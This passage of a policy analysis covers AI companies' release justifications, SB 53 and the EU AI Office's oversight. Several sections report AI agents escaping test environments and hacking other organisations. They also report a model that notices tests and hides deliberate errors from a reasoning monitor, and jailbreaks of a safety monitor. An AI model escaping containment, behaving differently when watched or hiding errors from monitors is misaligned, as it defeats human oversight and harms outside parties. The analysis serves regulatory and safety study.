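This central reason is formulaic by the substitution test, because the same sentence covers one model's risk in biology and another's in hacking, although the test results differed. Before releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI patched all seven universal attacks that the UK AI Security Institute had found. Before the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, testers found six universal jailbreaks in the monitor, and OpenAI decided to fix them without delaying the release. Readers can compare the two cases because OpenAI published the evidence.

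The earlier card explained more in one respect, because it listed four other remaining risks and gave a reason for accepting each. One was that users might obtain dangerous information by asking a series of harmless-looking questions. OpenAI called this risk low because of an experiment in which people without a background in biology took quizzes on making biological weapons, with and without ChatGPT agent. They averaged 50.5 percent with it and 44.7 percent without it on a quiz about the toxin abrin, and 36.9 percent with it and 37.8 percent without it on one about anthrax. The experiment could reliably detect only a large effect, so it was weak evidence of safety, but readers could judge it for themselves.

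The GPT-5.3-Codex card describes a similar risk, that attackers might split an operation into small steps that each look harmless. OpenAI labels this risk "under-studied" and does not say why it is acceptable.

The section on misalignment is the clearest addition. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critique posted a week after that system's release, pointed out that OpenAI had written nothing about misalignment. It also said the rule for when misalignment safeguards applied was ambiguous, which OpenAI acknowledged more than six months later. SB 53 requires large developers' frameworks to cover risks from internal use, so the law may have encouraged OpenAI to address misalignment. But OpenAI's own framework also required safeguards for internal use, and OpenAI attributed the new section to the model's hacking skills.

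### Whether the laws were the cause

Strong evidence suggests that the laws prompted some of what companies write. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework specifically to explain how its practices align with the two laws. In its Frontier Compliance Framework, Anthropic promises a changelog and justifications within 30 days of a material update, and Zhu found the wording almost identical to SB 53's.

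Legal duties did not always make commitments stronger. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In its February 2026 version, it changed this to at least every twelve months, explaining in its changelog that the change was to align "with regulatory obligations". Both SB 53 and the EU Code require an annual review, so Microsoft appears to have relaxed its own rule to the legal minimum.

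xAI's June 2026 revision is a similar case. The previous version set a limit for deploying a model, which had to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. In the new version, xAI writes that it applies "systemic risk acceptance criteria" with "a margin of security". These terms closely resemble the Code's, but a reader can no longer check a model against the old number. The old limit was very lenient, so losing it may have cost little in safety, though it did cost something in clarity.

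The evidence that the duties changed what companies write is much weaker for the reasons given in system cards. Companies may have given those reasons because they had already committed to doing so. Twelve developers published frameworks after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, and OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent followed the procedure in OpenAI's framework.

A second explanation is that the models became more dangerous. OpenAI published a long account of its safeguards in July 2025, when a model first reached High in biology, and again in February 2026, when it first treated a model as High in cybersecurity. It did not publish a new one in November 2025, when no model had reached a new tier. OpenAI kept GPT-5.2-Codex, the coding model released between the two OpenAI compared, below High in cybersecurity. This pattern fits the rise in capability better than the date SB 53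 took effect.

Neither explanation rules out a legal influence. Companies knew that regulation was coming and may have written their voluntary frameworks partly with it in mind. The law can also make a company keep a practice it would otherwise have dropped, and this effect would not show up in a comparison of documents from before and after the law.

If the laws had an effect, it would be hard to tell which one was responsible, because their duties began only five months apart and most leading American developers face both. Meta, which did not sign the Code, is an imperfect comparison because the AI Act still applies to it and the Code may influence it indirectly. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in July 2025 that the Code's safety chapter might shape expectations around the world.

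The effect of the duties would be clearer if a company that had never explained its releases began to do so after a duty took effect, for a model no more dangerous than its predecessor. None of these comparisons includes such a case. On the present evidence, the laws led companies to write new compliance documents and revise their frameworks, but companies give public reasons for releases mainly as a voluntary practice and because their models are becoming more capable.

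### Whether liability rewards vagueness

Critics could go further and argue that California's law discourages companies from explaining themselves. The argument runs as follows:

1. SB 53 penalises a large developer for making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and for breaking its own framework.
2. A precise statement is easier to prove false than a vague one, and a precise promise is easier to break.
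3. The law sets no minimum level of detail, so a company can be vague without breaking it.
4. Companies choose their words partly to limit their legal risk.
5. The law therefore encourages companies to write vaguely.

The exemption for honest and reasonable statements answers the objection well for system cards. Publishing detailed test results could even help a company rely on the exemption, because the results would show that the company had grounds for calling its filters adequate. A company that wrote only "our safeguards are robust" would have to produce those grounds later.

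The reply does not work for frameworks, because the exemption does not cover broken promises. A company that promises identity checks for any model that scores above a set threshold takes a legal risk that it could avoid by promising only "appropriate" safeguards. If the argument is right, frameworks will become vaguer, while system cards may not.

The system cards are consistent with this. OpenAI's cards for GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra, both published after SB 53 took effect, contain many exact figures that count against the company's conclusions.

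The evidence from frameworks is mixed. Zhu found that companies repeatedly removed numbers from their thresholds. Google DeepMind, for example, had described one threshold as a substantial acceleration in AI progress, "e.g. 2x", over the rates of 2020 to 2024. It later dropped the number and the dates, comparing progress only with "historical rates", and said it had "sharpened" its definitions. It made this change before SB 53 took effect, so liability already in force cannot explain it. xAI's removal of its MASK limit in June 2026 fits the argument about liability better.

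The share of changes that weakened a commitment fell slightly in 2026, from 78 to 72 percent. One would also expect that share to rise if the law were pushing companies strongly towards weaker promises. Google DeepMind's April revision strengthened ten commitments and weakened six, and Meta's 2026 revision added 57. These figures are only indirect evidence, because a company can weaken a promise while keeping it precise. Meta, for instance, openly replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models.

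Competition is another possible reason for looser promises. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and some made their pledges depend on what competitors do. A company worried about falling behind would want flexible wording even if no court could enforce its framework.

Companies also write vaguely under other disclosure laws. AB 2013, a California law on training data, took effect at about the same time as SB 53. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded with a short document containing sentences such as "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. Companies have other reasons to say little about training data, including trade secrets and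 copyright claims. The third premise may therefore matter more than the first, since a company with any reason to say little can do so if the law does not specify how much detail it must give.

The EU Code partly closes this gap by requiring measurable risk tiers for the main risks. A signatory cannot meet that requirement by promising "appropriate" safeguards, but the tiers it publishes may be less precise than those it gives the AI Office.

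## What regulators receive and what they have done with it

The fullest explanation of a model release may be the non-public Model Report that signatories of the EU Code must give the AI Office. The report must have almost no redactions, and it must explain the developer's safety margins and what would invalidate its justification for the release. OpenAI's and Anthropic's public system cards are weak on both points. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives confidential filings under SB 53, gets much less than the AI Office does.

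### What each regulator holds

No full Model Report appears to be public. Apart from the Commission's staff, the most likely readers are the members of the AI Act Scientific Panel, independent experts whom the Commission appointed in June 2026 to advise on enforcement. The Commission says each member has signed a declaration of confidentiality. The AI Office could therefore presumably show them the reports, but it does not appear to have said whether it has.

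The AI Office briefed the panel on its first enforcement actions at a meeting in Brussels on 23 November. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* does not assess the quality of the Model Reports, so outsiders can't tell from it whether companies have given the AI Office detailed justifications or only longer versions of their public assurances.

California's confidential filings are about companies' internal use of their own models. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a Cal OES web page, quotes the rule: a large developer must send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and communicates in writing. Cal OES explains that developers can submit them confidentially through an online portal. None appears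 to have become public.

A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and the summaries cover this period, which transparency reports can miss. But they don't give the reasons missing from those reports. Suppose the invented company let its staff use its new model for two months before selling it. In its summary, the company might state that the risk was low because only 300 employees had access. The Office would not learn why the company later considered its filters strong enough for the public. If summaries were due every three months, the company could even start using the model just after one summary and release it before the next.

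California therefore has no equivalent of the Model Report. SB 53 does not generally require a company that has written a full justification for a release to give it to the state. Lawmakers may learn even less than the Office. According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, the Office's reports to the Legislature and the Governor must omit anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security.

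### The AI Office's first formal questions

Until August 2026, the AI Office could engage with companies only informally, as Lawfare noted, so it depended on their goodwill. The EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June to share it, The Next Web reports.

The AI Office's new powers include the power to request documents, get access to models to test them, and require companies to correct problems, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (*EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission may also interview a company's staff during an investigation and that it was adding 38 people to the AI Office.

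These powers partly make up for the difficulty of fining a company for a thin Model Report. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request for information, giving misleading answers or blocking a model evaluation "is finable on its own". The AI Office could ask a company to explain a justification it found unclear, and the company would risk a fine for a misleading answer even if the model turned out to be safe.

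The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Many of the questions were about copyright. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) says the Office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

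Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the safety questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know:

- how companies protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor AI systems can steal a model;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
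- how they take account of safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent system cards don't describe any changes made because of outside advice. A company that properly answers the AI Office's question about outside recommendations would have to give examples or admit that it has none.

Virkkunen's list does not mention safety margins or the reasons for considering a risk acceptable. The AI Office may have asked about them anyway, or it may have found the Model Reports satisfactory on these points. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, and said some providers had received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. A company that received no request is therefore not necessarily under less scrutiny.

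### Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had got out of test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with both companies by the end of the month.

Both companies then gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) as reporting that the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. This is the closest thing to a reported official verdict on the companies' explanations, but it rests on one outlet's reporting. It also doesn't establish that the Model Reports were poor, because the documents may have been separate accounts of the incidents.

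The Scientific Panel contributed questions to these requests after a special meeting on 9 October. The companies had to list every time a model had breached containment, state whether the EU was affected, and explain how they had changed their risk assessments and their safety and security practices as a result.

By early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations but had not announced any. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, reports that proceedings could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was "currently assessing" the replies.

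### Whether the companies had to update their justifications

The Code can require a provider to update its Model Report after a serious incident involving the model or a similar one. Whether the summer's incidents triggered this duty depends on which models were involved and what the reports had claimed.

OpenAI's agents ran on unreleased models, according to MLex (2026), a regulatory news service. OpenAI would not yet have had to submit a Model Report for models it had not put on the market. But if its released models were similar to the ones that escaped, the incident was also evidence about them. An escape would directly undermine a report that relied on the company's ability to contain its models, but it would matter less to one whose main argument was that filters stop customers from misusing the model.

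Anthropic raised its public rating of the risk from misaligned models after disclosing its incidents, which suggests that the incidents affected its reasoning. If the justification in its Model Reports depended on the earlier rating, there was a strong case for updating them. Anthropic may have done so without the public knowing, since an update would be as confidential as the original.

The Commission does not appear to have said whether the duty applied, but it came close to raising the issue when it asked about changed risk assessments. A company that describes a major change would also have to consider whether its Model Reports were still valid.

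### Whether the AI Act covers testing

The AI Act does not apply to "research, testing and development" of models that are not yet on the market or in service. On a literal reading, this protects both companies, because their agents were taking part in tests. According to Stanciuc, legal experts raised this point in October.

One reply is that the exemption does not cover testing in the real world. A test that starts in a closed environment arguably becomes a real-world test once the agent reaches someone else's computers. A company could answer that the provision is about planned trials and that it never intended to test anything there. MLex describes the law as unclear on this point. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act can't be read as creating "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment.

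The Commission has suggested another reason the exemption might not apply. It told MLex that a company's internal use of a model, including testing of this kind, might count as placing the model on the market, and that it would assess each incident individually. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, objected that this did not provide enough legal certainty. Lagodinsky said the Act would need updating if the exemption did cover the incidents.

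If the Commission is right that internal use can count as placing a model on the market, a signatory might owe a Model Report when its staff start using the model, weeks or months before the public release. The AI Office would then receive the company's justification for the release while the company could still change its plans. However, companies would need to know in advance which internal uses count, and a case-by-case approach does not tell them.

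The AI Office could take a narrower route and use the update duty to ask whether a company's justification for a model already on sale is still true given what the tests revealed. The research exemption would be a weak defence, because the question would concern a released model rather than the tests themselves. This route would work only if the company had a similar model on the market. The people who spoke to Bloomberg described a broader theory, that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

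The Commission's 2026 rules let it keep a model off the market in urgent cases. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told MLex that the AI Office can't restrict models in the European market and that fines are its strongest power, but the first claim is hard to reconcile with those rules. His argument that a restriction might have little effect if people could still reach the model online is stronger.

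### California's record

California's regulators had less information when the same incidents became public. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to notify the Office of Emergency Services of a critical safety incident. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office, said that OpenAI's incident "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported his statement in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The public learned the details from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators.

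The threshold is high because SB 53 treats a model's loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a break-in that exposes data may not injure anyone. Less than two weeks after the hearing, OpenAI itself asked for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026).

The Attorney General does not appear to have announced any action under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months, including on the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. This does not show that companies have complied, because investigations can be confidential and the public would not see a company's failure to send the required internal-use summaries.

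Critics of the law had expected a lack of cases. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would have to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex began in a similar way, when a watchdog compared a public system card with a public framework. The watchdog would have had much less evidence if OpenAI had not disclosed how it interpreted the rule.

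The Attorney General also has little power to make the law clearer. The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer, *California’s SB 53*, notes that earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General update the law's definitions by regulation. Under the final version, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the Legislature.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, is more hopeful about the law. Scott Singer led the writing, and his co-authors include Marta Ziosi, who helped chair the drafting of the EU Code. The report describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify their claims. It identifies early choices that will shape how this works, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials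 should sort through information about incidents.

The Carnegie report also says California still needs to strengthen the organisations and methods for evaluating models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The 10 August hearing supports the recommendation on incidents, since the Office responsible for receiving reports was not entitled to one about OpenAI's agents.

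The two reports disagree partly about timing. Americans for Responsible Innovation asked whether SB 53 was good enough to become the national standard, while the Carnegie report treats it as a first step that generates evidence for later laws. But verification under SB 53 remains weak. Lawmakers removed independent audits from the bill, and the confidential summaries contain too little information to check a release decision. More detailed frameworks would help, because they would make it easier for the Attorney General to prove that a company had broken a specific promise.

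### What a regulator could check

A regulator with a full Model Report still has to decide how much of it to believe. Some claims are easy to check, and others may be impossible to verify. The table uses claims that the invented company might make about its model.

| Claim | How a regulator could check it |
|---|---|
| The adjusted score was 51 percent | Redo the sum from the figures in the report |
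| The model scored 38 percent on the hacking tasks | Run the tasks again with access to the model |
| The company fixed its 13-point margin before it saw the score | Read dated internal records and interview staff |
| The filters failed in fewer than 1 percent of attempts | Have new testers attack the filters |
| The model never acts against the company's wishes when it thinks nobody is watching | No test of its behaviour could settle this |

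The last claim is different because a model that can recognise a test may behave well only during the test. A safe model and one that hides its misbehaviour would then produce the same results, so the regulator would learn little from a pass.

Suppose officials think there is a 10 percent chance that a model would hide misbehaviour in this way. A safe model always passes their test, and a model that hides misbehaviour passes 95 percent of the time because it usually recognises the test. After a pass, the chance that the model is hiding misbehaviour is (0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 9.5 percent, barely lower than before the test. If such a model recognised the test less often and passed only half the time, the chance would fall to about 5.3 percent. The value of a pass therefore depends on how well the model can recognise tests, which officials may not know.

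Rare failures are hard to rule out by testing, even if a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If a model completes 3,000 test runs without a failure, officials can be about 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 runs (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). If customers then give it a million similar tasks, up to 1,000 failures would be consistent with that result.

The public filings suggest that this problem already arises in practice. During Apollo Research's tests, GPT-6 Astra often mentioned that it might be being tested. In OpenAI's tests, it could hide most of its deliberate errors from a monitor that read its reasoning. A company could report both sets of tests accurately and still be unable to show a regulator that the model would behave well in use.

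Despite this argument, a test can still prove that a model has a dangerous ability, because a model can't fake a working attack. Tests can also expose serious misbehaviour that nobody was looking for, as they did in the summer's incidents. But they are much weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability or tendency, which is usually what a justification for release depends on. To check this, a regulator would need evidence from outside the tests, such as records of how the model behaved during months of ordinary work.

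### Auditors and evaluators inside companies

Independent auditors could check many of the claims that a regulator has no time to investigate. Lawmakers dropped a requirement for yearly audits from SB 53. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the audits would have started after a delay to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Auditors could have found, for example, that the invented company had tested its filters for one week when its framework required a month, but they would have been less useful for deciding whether a month was enough.

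The AI Office is developing a system for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence, and it discussed a proposal with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should have expertise in the risk they assess and be free from the company's managerial, financial or operational influence. A published score would help readers of a system card judge how qualified and independent its "outside experts" were, but it would not show how much time or access they had.

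Embedded evaluation goes further. The European Commission's *Call for participants* defines it as giving qualified independent evaluators employee-like access to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The call cites proposals from GovAI, Apollo Research and the AI Evaluator Forum, and invites experts to an online workshop in January 2027. The access under discussion could include training data, logs of internal use, monitoring systems, incident records and advance notice of new training methods.

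This would address part of the problem with behavioural tests. An embedded evaluator could study how a model acted during real work, when there were fewer signs of a test. The evaluator could also check whether the company's stated reasons were its real ones. If the invented company's emails showed that staff had picked the 13-point margin after seeing the score, an embedded evaluator might find them. The AI Office could request the same emails, but it would first have to suspect that they existed.

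Neither kind of evidence would be conclusive. A model capable of hiding its intentions in tests might also hide them in real work, especially if it knew someone was reading the logs. Evaluators would also need far more than the few days or weeks that Apollo and METR had with recent models.

Close access conflicts with independence. An evaluator who spends a year among a company's staff may come to share their assumptions, or may avoid criticism to be invited back. The AI Office raises the possibility of rotating evaluators and imposing cooling-off periods, which would reduce this risk but leave evaluators knowing less about the company. Apollo, which has already tested OpenAI's models, could gain work from a requirement for embedded evaluators, so its proposal deserves the same scrutiny as a company's account of its own safety.

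Confidentiality is the other difficulty, because if the company controls what an evaluator can publish, the evaluator's report could become another document that only regulators see. The workshop will consider what evaluators should have the right to publish, how long a company could delay a report, and whether the report should indicate if the removed material affects its conclusions. An evaluator could then tell the public that a company's reasons held up without revealing how its filters work.
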